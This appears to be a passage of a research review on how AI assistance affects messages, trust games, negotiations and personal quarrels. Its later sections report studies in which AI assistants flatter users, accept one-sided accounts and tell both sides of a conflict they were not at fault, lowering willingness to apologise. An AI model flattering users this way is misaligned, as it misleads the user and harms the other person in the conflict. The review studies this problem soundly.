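The researchers gave the conciliatory assistant everyone's answers to an opinion survey from before the session, so it had information about the other participants' views. A private assistant would have this information only if it exchanged it with the other people's assistants. The result may therefore apply better to a single assistant that serves a whole group. Everyone in a session also had the same kind of help, so the experiment can't show whether one conciliatory person in a room would have been enough to produce the same result.

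### What readers do when they know

Hohenstein's participants could only guess whether an AI had helped, but other researchers have told readers outright. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to imagine that they had organised a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. They then read a message of thanks, an apology, a brag or a reproach from John. About half also saw a label saying that AI had helped write parts of the message. Everyone rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

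| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label lowered John's rating by about a point when he apologised and by a little less when he said thank you. It raised his rating slightly when he bragged or blamed someone, but those gains could be due to chance. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that readers treat a labelled message as weaker evidence about the sender, not as evidence that he is cold. Asked why John had used AI, readers most often said he needed help finding the words, and few thought it reflected badly on his feelings. But they did think he was less competent.

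An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 119 people, measured how much a label weakens the evidence. Readers judged how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write as John did. The researchers turned the answers into a score, where 0.5 means that the message gives no evidence of whether he is warm or cold and higher values indicate warmth. The same apology scored 0.75 without a label and 0.50 with one. The theory of costly signals predicts this result for an apology that took no effort. If both people in a quarrel labelled their messages, their apologies would do less to repair it, while their accusations might hurt as much as before.

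Few people attach such labels in practice, and Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested what happens without them. They showed each of 647 Americans one of four emails written by ChatGPT, such as a thank-you note from a close friend or a job application. They told some readers that the sender had written every word, some that AI had generated the whole message, some that either was possible, and the rest nothing. Readers then rated the sender on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence. The figures below average standardised ratings, so one unit is roughly one standard deviation.

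| What readers knew | Average impression of the sender |
|---|---|
| Sender wrote it all | 0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Either was possible | 0.13 |
| AI generated it all | −0.94 |

Readers who were told nothing about how the email was written judged the sender as though he had certainly written it himself. A reminder that AI might have written it lowered their opinion of him only a little. If people average the two possibilities by how likely they think each is, this drop implies that they put the chance of AI at 19%. Yet 46% of these readers had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

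A second experiment gave the same results, according to PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, and people who often wrote with AI were no more suspicious than anyone else. The two experiments included more than 1,300 people, according to a University of Michigan article. Hohenstein's participants may therefore have become suspicious partly because the researchers asked them about AI. But Zhu and Molnar collected their first data in November 2024, and readers may have grown warier since.

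Suspicion of AI use can also hurt people who write everything themselves. In three experiments reported in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) asked people to review press releases by invented freelancers. When reviewers suspected a freelancer of using AI, they rated the writing lower and were less willing to hire the person. There was some evidence that reviewers suspected certain groups more than others, for example men more than women.

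### When money depends on trust

*Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, involving 1,637 people, that used a trust game in which readers could lose money. A writer first sends a reader a message asking for trust. The reader then decides how many of 10 points, each worth 10 cents, to send to the writer. The experimenters triple whatever the reader sends, and the writer decides how much to give back. If the reader sends all 10, the writer has 30 and could return 15, which would leave both better off, or could keep everything. Half the writers had a tool based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, that suggested how to continue their sentences. The readers had no assistant.

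The tool made almost no difference to trust. In the first experiment, readers sent similar amounts whether or not the writer had help, and whether or not the readers knew about it. In the second, which had many more writers, messages written without AI earned slightly more points, but AI use explained only about 1% of the variation. Readers who knew about the AI didn't penalize writers for using it. Writers with the tool finished sooner, so they gained more trust per minute of writing.

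This seems to contradict the large penalties that Khadpe and colleagues and Zhu and Molnar found. One possible reason is that the messages had different purposes. An apology is supposed to show something about its writer. In the trust game, the reader mainly needs to know whether a stranger will return the points, and a human still decides that. The amount of AI text also differed. Zhu and Molnar's readers learned that the sender hadn't changed a word, whereas the trust-game tool only offered continuations. In the trust game, messages with a larger share of AI text earned slightly fewer points.

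The assisted messages were longer and warmer but contained fewer numbers, perhaps because they made fewer concrete promises, such as "I'll return 15". Purcell and colleagues did not assess whether the trust was deserved. If assisted writers returned less than unassisted writers, readers who trusted both equally would have done worse with the assisted ones.

People reacted more strongly when an AI made the other person's decision. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five short games for money. In every game, ChatGPT could decide for one of the two players, who still received the winnings. The table shows how people treated partners who decided for themselves and partners for whom ChatGPT decided.

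| What people did | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in a stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most popular option when trying to match | 69% | 60% |
| Amount offered out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

The stag hunt helps to explain the pattern. In this game, each player earns 8 if both cooperate, and a player who abandons a cooperating partner earns only 5. A player who wants to earn more therefore has a reason to defect only if they doubt that their partner will cooperate, so the lower figure for ChatGPT suggests mistrust more than greed. The mistrust was misplaced, because ChatGPT cooperated every time in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, but players got no feedback between games and couldn't find this out. It also didn't help when the absent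 player had answered seven questions about their personality to make ChatGPT's choices more like their own.

When players couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved as if it were a person. Zhu and Molnar found the same with emails, and here people had money at stake. Dvorak and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023, so its play is out of date, though people's reluctance to deal with a delegate may not be. They never let both players delegate. If both did, a person who mistrusted the other side's AI could act on that mistrust only through the instructions they gave their own AI.

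### Why people may keep quiet

Senders have good reason to hide their use of AI if readers penalise it but rarely suspect it unless told. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, a sender who kept quiet scored 0.43 and one whose AI use was known scored −0.94. If getting caught after keeping quiet scored even lower, say −2, keeping quiet would still score higher on average than being open, as long as the risk of getting caught was below 56%.

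People who write their own messages have little reason to say so either. Readers thought no better of a sender they knew had written the email than of one they knew nothing about. Readers already assume that people write their own emails, so senders don't face the pressure that would make bicycle sellers show their repair-shop offers.

Beliefs about what other people do may add to the temptation. *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (Purcell, Dong and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the researchers behind the trust game, surveyed 477 people in Britain and 765 in the United States about AI tools that alter text, voice or video. Americans rated their own likelihood of using such tools at 40 out of 100, but other people's at 71. They also expected others to be less responsible. People thought principles would guide their own use much more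 than other people's. When they found a tool 10 points more acceptable, they rated their own likelihood of using it about 8 points higher, but other people's only about 3 points higher.

Purcell and colleagues warn that such pessimism could be self-fulfilling, and secrecy is one way this might happen. People who think everyone else uses AI without much concern for whether it is acceptable may feel that admitting their own use would only put them at a disadvantage. If enough people think this way, secret use becomes as common as they feared. The British participants rated secret use less acceptable than open use (2.7 versus 3.4 on a five-point scale). In the American survey, each person judged only one of the two, and the gap almost disappeared. Disapproval may therefore do little to stop secret use by people who aren't thinking about how it differs from open use.

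These expectations may have changed. PsyPost's *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* dates the survey data to 2021 and 2022, before many of today's tools were in wide use. By late 2024, Zhu and Molnar's participants underestimated how many people wrote messages with AI, and they thought their own friends and relatives did so less than the general public. People may therefore expect the worst of others in general but still trust the individual emails they receive.

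Direct evidence that secrecy encourages people to use AI is modest so far. In the games that Dvorak and colleagues ran, people handed 38% of their decisions to ChatGPT when the other player would know and 41% when they wouldn't.

### Strangers with little to fight over

Almost everyone who interacted in these experiments did so with a stranger, and the stakes were small. A writer in the trust game could hold at most 30 points, or 3 dollars. Both people in each of Hohenstein's pairs were workers discussing how to protect workers, so they weren't on opposite sides. Huq's participants disagreed about politics, but they had nothing to divide and could leave every three minutes. The trust game and Dvorak's games set people's interests against each other, but the players made one decision at a time and couldn't reply.

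None of these experiments therefore studied a conversation between two people who each had an assistant and whose interests really conflicted. Theory predicts bluffing, deadlock and escalation in such conversations. An experiment could create the conflict by having people haggle over a price. A quarrel between partners would also involve a shared past, and each partner might consult an assistant that flatters them.

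A chat of a few minutes also can't capture the effects of time. Readers who learned that AI had written a message found out immediately, and it was a single message from someone they would never meet. A man who finds out after a year that an assistant drafted his wife's apologies has to reconsider all of them, and an assistant may have drafted some of his own.

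## Experiments on negotiation between assisted people

People in negotiation experiments have conflicting interests, unlike those in the chat studies. In Zhu and colleagues' trading game, 243 people in 81 groups of three competed for money by swapping coloured chips. Every group played three games in random order, one with each kind of assistant: adviser, coach and delegate. All three players in a game had access to the same kind, and each decided turn by turn whether to use it.

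### The chip game

A chip's value differs from player to player, and players know only their own values. On each turn, one player proposes a swap and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade. The game ends after nine turns, when everyone has made three proposals and answered six. Players earn any increase in the total value of their chips. The bonus averaged $4.50, on top of $10 for taking part.

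Some proposals create more joint gain than others. Suppose a red chip is worth 20 cents to Ana and 50 cents to Ben, while a green chip is worth 60 cents to Ana and 40 cents to Ben. If Ana swaps one red chip for one green chip, she gains 40 cents and Ben gains 10. If she gives 7 red chips for 3 green ones, she still gains 40 cents, but Ben gains $2.30. The second trade creates more than five times as much joint gain, but it looks unfair, and Ana can't see Ben's values. People without AI tend to propose small, even swaps.

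Zhu and colleagues score each group by its total gain as a percentage of the largest total gain possible in that game. Their baseline is an earlier experiment with the same rules and pay, in which 72 groups without AI averaged 53.7%. The assistants ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. When it played all three positions in simulation, it averaged 59.5%, modestly better than the human groups.

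| Assistant available | Players who preferred it | Group's share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (earlier experiment) | 21% | 53.7% |
| Adviser | 44% | 54.3% |
| Coach | 15% | 56.3% |
| Delegate | 19% | 62.1% |

Only the delegate's results differed noticeably from the baseline. If delegates had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 times in 100 (p = 0.033). But Zhu and colleagues compared three roles with the baseline, which makes it more likely that at least one would differ by chance. The standard correction for this raises the figure to 10 in 100, above the usual threshold of 5.

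The baseline groups also played at a different time, and people were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI. The comparison between roles is more reliable because every group played with all three roles, but someone who watched a delegate make bold offers in the first game may have made similar offers on their own in the next.

People who preferred the adviser often mentioned control. They could review and change its suggestions before sending them, but couldn't take back a turn once they had handed it to the delegate. The instructions deliberately left out how good the AI was, so some of the reluctance to delegate may have been ordinary caution about an unknown tool.

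### The human filter

Zhu and colleagues use a "human filter" to explain why the same model helped as a delegate but not as an adviser. The delegate's offers reached the other players unchanged, but in the other two roles people skipped, edited or ignored the AI's ideas, which pulled trades back towards what people do anyway. In coach games, players changed their offer after only 30.5% of the coach's comments. When they had already decided whether to accept someone else's offer, they stuck to their decision 96% of the time.

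The numbers for the adviser fit this explanation less well. Players asked the adviser for help with 55% of their proposals and used the delegate for 49%, so the delegate's lead can't be due to players skipping the adviser more often. They changed about 29% of the offers that the adviser suggested. Roughly half of those changes made the trade smaller and more than a third made it larger. On average, the changes cut about half a chip from offers of 12 or 13 chips. Overall, about 39% of proposals in adviser games were unaltered AI proposals, compared with 49% in delegate games, which is a real difference but a small one to explain the delegate's whole lead.

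Acceptance may matter as much. The last column of this table multiplies the other two.

| Assistant available | Proposals accepted | Joint gain per accepted trade | Joint gain per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44.4% | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Coach | 51.0% | 2.82 | 1.44 |
| Delegate | 48.3% | 3.20 | 1.55 |

A proposal in a delegate game produced 19% more joint gain than one in an adviser game. About half of the difference comes from better trades, as we would expect from the filter. The other half comes from more frequent acceptance, which may be due to chance, since Zhu and colleagues found no significant differences in acceptance between the roles.

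Speed is another possible cause. The model took over 10 seconds of a 60-second turn to respond. A player with an adviser or coach then had to read the answer and act on it, while the delegate acted at once.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the filter has a purpose. An even swap shows the other player that you are fair, and people who will meet again may benefit more from being seen as fair than from an extra dollar. Their game couldn't test this because it paid players only for chips.

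### Gains for people who did not delegate

In this experiment, players who bargained without a delegate did not lose out to those who used one, though that is an obvious worry. In games where others could use the delegate, players who never used it for a proposal achieved 21.8% of the possible gain each. The average player in the baseline groups achieved 17.9%, and the players who delegated achieved 20.1%.

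Zhu and colleagues call the delegate a market maker because it offers everyone larger and more valuable trades. Ana's 7-for-3 offer is an example, since most of the gain goes to Ben. In the experiment, people who accepted a delegate's offer gained more than people who accepted an offer made without AI, while the delegate's user gained slightly less per trade.

The 21.6% is much less certain than it looks. Its p-value is 0.054, or 0.16 after correction. The non-users also chose not to delegate, and Zhu and colleagues warn that some of them were probably just good at the game. Players who wanted no AI found the game less of an effort, which was associated with higher earnings. Adviser games provide a check because the AI's offers led to a similar number of trades there. If those offers helped everyone, non-users should have gained there too, but they achieved 16.2%, slightly below the baseline.

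One other result supports the market-maker account. Trades that people proposed by hand created more joint gain in delegate games (3.11) than in adviser games (2.68) or coach games (2.75). Players may have learned from the delegate's offers that big, uneven swaps can work. But the same pattern would appear if skilled players chose to play by hand, and only an experiment that forces some people to delegate could separate the two explanations.

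The game's most important omission is conversation. Players can exchange only offers, so an assistant can't invent a rival bidder, claim to be poor, flatter or insult anyone, or ask Ben which colour he likes best. Most of the problems that theory predicts for two assisted people, and some of the remedies, depend on words. The game is good evidence that AI can find better trades, but it provides almost no evidence about whether two assistants would talk their users into a quarrel.

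### When the other players know

Zhu and colleagues also hid each player's use of AI from the others. They concede that the spillovers might vanish if people knew, because players might become defensive. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) tested the effect of such knowledge in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*. Their 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points, for ten rounds. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. Each player saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI", but all the players were human and none knew their own label.

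In groups with both labels, players whom the others saw as AI earned £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players seen as human. They were included in the final deal less often, in 83.5% of rounds compared with 88.2%, but this accounts for only 29% of the gap. The main reason was that they got worse terms when they were included. The bias was already present in the first proposals, in which human-labelled players facing one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the supposed human and 2.4 to the supposed AI.

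In half of the conditions, the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a person. This barely reduced the gap, which was £0.148 per round for these delegates and £0.160 for independent AIs. So people may end up with less money if they send a delegate, even one that bargains exactly as they would.

How much a player loses by being labelled an AI depends on how many others in the group have the same label. The gap between players with and without the label was £0.223 when one player in the group had it and £0.117 when two did. When all three had it, they averaged £0.768, about 5% less than the £0.805 in groups labelled all human. Every deal splits the same 12 points, so suspicion mostly moves money from players with the label to players without it, which can't happen when everyone has it. The all-AI groups are an imperfect model of a world where everyone delegates to an AI, because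 each player in them believed they were a human facing two machines.

The penalty may apply only to AIs that make the decisions. In *Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation*, Bahmani (2026) told some negotiators that their counterpart had used AI for training or assistance. Across two studies, knowing this had no overall effect on the negotiators' own results. Women tended to do worse when they knew, while men did about the same, but the evidence for this difference was mixed, and the studies supported neither of Bahmani's psychological explanations. The money games showed a similar contrast between AI that helps with a message and AI that decides.

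### Executives who prepared with AI

*When AI Joins the Table* (Rana, 2025) reports an experiment that compared helping one side with helping both, and let people talk freely. The 120 participants were senior executives taking negotiation courses at business schools. They role-played a case in which a law firm that is splitting up sells specialised law books to another firm. The case has several issues, so each side can give way on one in return for another, as the bicycle seller and buyer could with the lock and the child seat.

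Buyers did 48.2% better than their counterparts when only the buyer had AI, and sellers did 40.6% better when only the seller had it. When both had AI, joint gains were 84.4% higher than in negotiations without it, and the two sides' gains differed by 2.2%.

Rana has written a full article about the experiment, but these figures come from a summary deposited in an online research repository in January 2025. The summary gives no raw scores, margins of error or formula for joint gain, so each percentage needs some interpretation.

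The first two apparently compare the assisted person with the unassisted person they negotiated with. In the bicycle sale, with a joint gain of $40, a buyer who gained 48.2% more than the seller would get $23.88 and the seller $16.12. That is about a 60–40 split, which leaves the buyer only 19% better off than an even split would. The percentage also doesn't show whether the total grew or shrank, so we can't use it to work out how much better an assisted buyer did than a buyer without AI, which is the comparison we most want.

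The 84.4% figure compares totals, which is more useful, but it is surprisingly large. If the case has a maximum joint gain, the pairs without AI reached at most 54% of it, because an 84.4% increase from there already reaches the maximum. Experienced executives may have left nearly half the value unclaimed, or Rana's scoring may have given open-ended credit for creative ideas, which AI supplies in quantity. The summary reports a 58.5% increase in "creative solution development" but doesn't say how it was measured.

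Rana describes a design with two factors, role and AI, and 15 runs of each condition. With four conditions and one person on each side, that would account for all 120 executives, although the summary refers to "teams". The summary also doesn't mention random assignment. The courses ran at several schools between May and November 2024, and if whole classes received the same condition, differences between classes would look like effects of AI.

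The summary also omits what the control group did while the AI groups trained. The training lasted two and a half hours, including an hour of practice on negotiation scenarios. If only the AI groups had this training, part of their advantage may come from the practice. Feedback between rounds can help too. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *PON AI Summit* reports that comments on people's mistakes from ACE, a coaching system built on transcripts from MBA students, improved their next negotiation.

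A better control would give everyone the same advice and vary only how they receive it. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) did this with 267 people who were preparing to ask for a raise, a promotion or time off. Some used a purpose-built AI coach, some used ordinary ChatGPT, and some read a handbook with the same negotiation advice as the coach. The handbook scored higher than both AIs on usability and on how empowered people felt. These results reflect how people felt about their preparation, not how their negotiations turned out, but they show why comparing people who have AI with people who have no help is a weak test.

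Rana has a commercial interest in the study's results. *The Future of Negotiation*, an episode of the podcast AI meets Negotiation Expertise, presents the study and directs listeners to Rana's negotiation business, NegoAI. In another episode, *Negotiation Preparation with Deepak AI*, Rana demonstrates NegoAI's preparation assistant. This interest is a reason to want to see the data, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

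The first episode also contradicts the deposited summary on a central point, whether assistants increase information sharing. According to the summary, pairs with two-sided help shared 28.7% more information, but the episode's description attributes their success to new ways of finding solutions "despite decreased information sharing". If assistants make people more open, they reduce the fear of exploitation that, in theory, causes lost deals. That would also fit the older experiments, cited by Yang and Nyarko, in which exchanging information raised joint gains. If AI instead finds the good trades without disclosure, each assistant must be guessing what the other side wants, and two assistants built on similar models might make similar guesses.

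The executives used AI for an hour beforehand and during one three-minute break in 35 minutes of talking. Neither assistant read the other side's messages as they arrived or drafted replies. The study therefore tested preparation, which is probably the safest way for AI to help both sides because the people still do the talking.

### Live suggestions

Researchers have been testing live negotiation help for some time, mostly by giving it to only one side. *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation* (2019) paired strangers as buyers and sellers and gave only the sellers tips, either as a fixed list at the start or as suggestions that changed with the conversation. One tip was to turn down a low offer by saying that your spouse won't let you go that low. This is Schelling's tactic of claiming to have no authority to concede, and it may work well on a buyer who hears it for the first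 time. Because only the sellers were coached, the study can't show what happens when the buyer's coach suggests the same tactic.

A larger trial has the same limitation, because its AI helps only the buyers. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) registers a field experiment on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, with 2,000 randomised contacts between buyers and real sellers. The experiment was due to end in May 2026, and its registration gives no results. The trial should produce the best evidence so far on one-sided help in trades involving real goods and money.

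The design closest to two assisted people bargaining in real time comes from Harang Ju of MIT, in a summary published by the Harvard Program on Negotiation. Ju's team randomly assigned paired participants to negotiate by chat with no AI or with AI suggestions for their messages. Some suggestions only improved fluency, while others also encouraged warmth or dominance. In terms of Richardson's equations, a dominance prompt raises a person's reaction to hostility and a warmth prompt may lower it, so pairs in which both people had dominance prompts would directly test escalation. The summary describes the hypotheses and design but no findings, and it doesn't specify whether two people in a pair could have different prompts.

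There appear to be no published results on the central case, in which two people with opposed interests talk freely and each has an assistant that drafts their replies.

### Dilemma or not

In the adoption game, two-sided assistance could either lower a pair's total from 100 to 90, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma, or raise it to 120. Setting the total without AI to 100 puts the results on the same scale. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the standard errors that Zhu and colleagues report and not corrected for multiple comparisons.

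| Help available to everyone | Total gain (no AI = 100) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser, chip game | 101 | 87 to 116 |
| Coach, chip game | 105 | 90 to 119 |
| Delegate, chip game | 116 | 101 to 130 |
| Preparation with AI, Rana | 184 | not in the summary |

All four estimates are above 100, so the evidence weakly favours the version without a dilemma. After the correction, the delegate result still rules out a fall to 90 but no longer rules out a slight one. The adviser result is compatible with a fall to 90, and Rana's summary gives too little detail for its figure to add much. More importantly, both experiments gave AI a good chance to find value but little chance to destroy it. A fall would come from bluffing and from deals that fail because both sides hold out, but players in the chip game can't bluff in words, and Rana's assistants were absent for most of the bargaining.

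Only Rana's figures support the other half of the adoption game, the claim that having an assistant always leaves a person better off. Suppose two executives without AI would split the total evenly, 50 each. An assisted buyer who takes 60% of the total gets more than 50 as long as one-sided help hasn't shrunk the total by more than about 16%. If the other side already has AI, adopting it too looks even better, since each person would then get about 92. On these numbers, everyone should adopt an assistant, and everyone would gain if they all did.

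Openness would reduce the reward for being first, but probably not remove it. In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, players with the AI label in mixed groups earned 10% less than players in all-human groups. If the same loss applied to the only person with an assistant in the adoption game, their payoff would drop from 65 to 58.5, still more than the 50 they would get without one.

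## Studies of advice to one side of a personal conflict

An assistant can affect the outcome of a personal quarrel just by changing what its user believes about who was in the wrong, even if it writes nothing to the other person.

### How private advice could feed a quarrel

Suppose Sam misses Leila's birthday dinner because he stayed late at work, and Leila complains about him in a group chat with their friends. Each of them then asks an assistant who was in the wrong. Leila describes the missed dinner but leaves out the group chat, while Sam describes the group chat and mentions the dinner only in passing. Both assistants tell their users that they have every right to be hurt. Leila had meant to apologise for the group chat, but now she writes to Sam that she is waiting for his apology. Sam pastes her message into his assistant as further proof of how she treats him.

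For a quarrel to escalate in this way, six things have to happen:

1. Each person gives their assistant a selective account.
2. The assistant agrees with it.
3. The person becomes surer of being in the right.
4. They become less willing to apologise or make amends.
5. They send a harder message than they would have sent alone.
6. The other person, who has gone through the same steps, answers in kind.

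The agreement in the second step could come from sycophancy, but also from missing information. An impartial adviser would side with Leila or Sam depending on whose account they believed. Making assistants less flattering would therefore solve only part of the problem.

### How often assistants take the user's side

Selective telling is hard to study because researchers usually see only the user's account. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides limited evidence from about 38,000 conversations in which people asked the company's assistant, Claude, what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships, where Claude often simply agreed that the other person was in the wrong. People also argued with Claude more about relationships than about other topics (in 21% of conversations,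 compared with an average of 15%), sometimes by adding many details that favoured their side. So users may make their account more one-sided when the assistant disagrees. Across all topics, sycophancy was twice as common when people pushed back (18% versus 9%).

An assistant can also take sides without giving a verdict. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses its title term for an AI's excessive protection of the user's self-image. For example, if someone asks how to approach a difficult coworker, the AI may accept without question that the coworker is difficult. The eight models tested, all old by now, accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies to personal questions, while human advisers did so in 60%.

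Some of the same researchers followed this with a larger study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models on three sets of questions. One set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users judge whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. They report that, across all three sets, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% appears to mean percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design.

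Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, come closest to testing both sides of a quarrel. They took 1,000 conflicts from the same forum in two versions, one told by the person the forum had cleared and one from the side of the person at fault. They asked four assistants for only a verdict on each version, through both the consumer apps and the developer interface. The table shows how often an assistant told both sides that they were not in the wrong.

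| Assistant | Consumer app | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |

Most research on sycophancy uses the developer interface, so it may understate how sycophantic three of these four assistants are with ordinary users. The test did not allow a verdict of shared blame, and an impartial judge who heard two one-sided stories might also have cleared both people. But the effect on a couple would be the same whatever the reason. If both partners had used the same app, both would have returned to the argument with a favourable verdict in a fifth to nearly half of these conflicts.

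Reddit may be an unfair standard of comparison. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, point out that its users tend to be argumentative, which makes AI look more agreeable. They had ChatGPT or another participant advise people in a live chat about how much money to give to charity. The AI affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers, so the gap remains when the human advisers are ordinary strangers.

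### What agreement does to the user

Cheng and colleagues tested the next steps in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum, in which its users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The instructions for this chat, given in the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), required one version of the AI to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as the opposite.

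Afterwards, people rated how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the sycophantic AI than with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
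| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people knew far more than they had told the AI. In that experiment, willingness to repair was 10% lower with the sycophantic AI (95% interval for the difference: 0.22 to 0.75 points). A warm tone made no difference to either rating. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the effect.

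People in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. At these rates, if two people were both at fault and wrote without seeing each other's messages, the chance that neither would apologise or admit fault would be about 6% with critical advice to both and 25% with sycophantic advice to both. However, a message without an apology isn't necessarily hostile, and nobody received these messages.

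The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no group without advice. The gap in willingness to repair could exist because flattery reduced willingness, because criticism increased it, or both. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval. The experiments provide good evidence that a critical assistant would lead to more apologies than a flattering one, but much less evidence that people apologise less with a flattering assistant than with no assistant, which is the comparison the escalation story depends on.

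*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic AI or an impartial one. After a single conversation, those who had talked to the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. These results and the earlier ones can both be right, because blaming someone isn't the same as refusing to apologise to them. But part of the large effect in the earlier experiments probably came from the critical AI.

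### Why people prefer the flattering assistant

People in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues liked the sycophantic AI better, even though it made them less willing to make up with the other person. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". According to the preprint, such descriptions were about as common for the sycophantic AI as for the critical one, so people apparently couldn't tell from the conversation that the AI was flattering them.

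Telling people that the advice came from an AI didn't help either. They trusted it less than advice they thought a person had written, but it swayed them just as much.

In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. Most (54.6%) preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was most useful. Such preferences give companies a reason to build flattering assistants, especially if they train their models on user ratings. The user enjoys the reassurance, but some of the harm falls on a partner who never gets an apology and has no say in which assistant the user picks.

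Companies can still work to reduce sycophancy. Anthropic trained newer models on invented relationship dilemmas in which the user pushes back, then tested them on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. So much changes between versions that the company can't say how much of the drop came from the new training data.

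### Three weeks of advice

In their main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, mostly about something unwise they were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions than people with the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). The effect is small, since if you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic AI would be less satisfied about 56% of the time. People with the sycophantic AI spent as much time with other people as before, and felt no less understood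 by them.

The standard of comparison seems to have changed. People with the neutral AI felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI. With the sycophantic AI, this gap was only 0.13 points. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction, though they didn't vary the gap directly.

Results from a shorter experiment with 592 people are consistent with this. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, people expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand their situation. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough. Both effects were small, and stronger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners.

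This suggests that, instead of escalating their conflict, Leila and Sam may each feel so well understood by their assistants that neither sees much point in talking to the other. They would exchange fewer harsh messages, but they might never learn what the other was upset about. The trial doesn't show how common this is, because it measured satisfaction with social life in general, not what happened between two people in conflict.

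### When advice changes nothing, or helps

In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, highly agreeable advice had no detectable effect on a decision with real money at stake. People decided how to split a £97 lottery prize they might win between themselves and a malaria charity. On average, they gave the charity £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the data don't rule out a moderate effect. They are compatible with AI advice having lowered the average donation by up to about £10 or raised it by up to about £1, compared with no advice.

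Judging from the chats, the advice had so little effect because the model accommodated what people already wanted. When the researchers asked it directly how it would split the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. As an adviser, it suggested giving an average of only £36.70, about the same as human advisers did. People's initial plans strongly predicted their final decisions.

An assistant that endorses its user's plan may therefore do little harm if the user would have gone ahead anyway. It is more likely to do harm when the user is wavering, like Leila with her half-planned apology, or when a friend or a night's sleep would have changed their mind. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about quarrels, because donating to a charity involves no grievance and no other person who responds.

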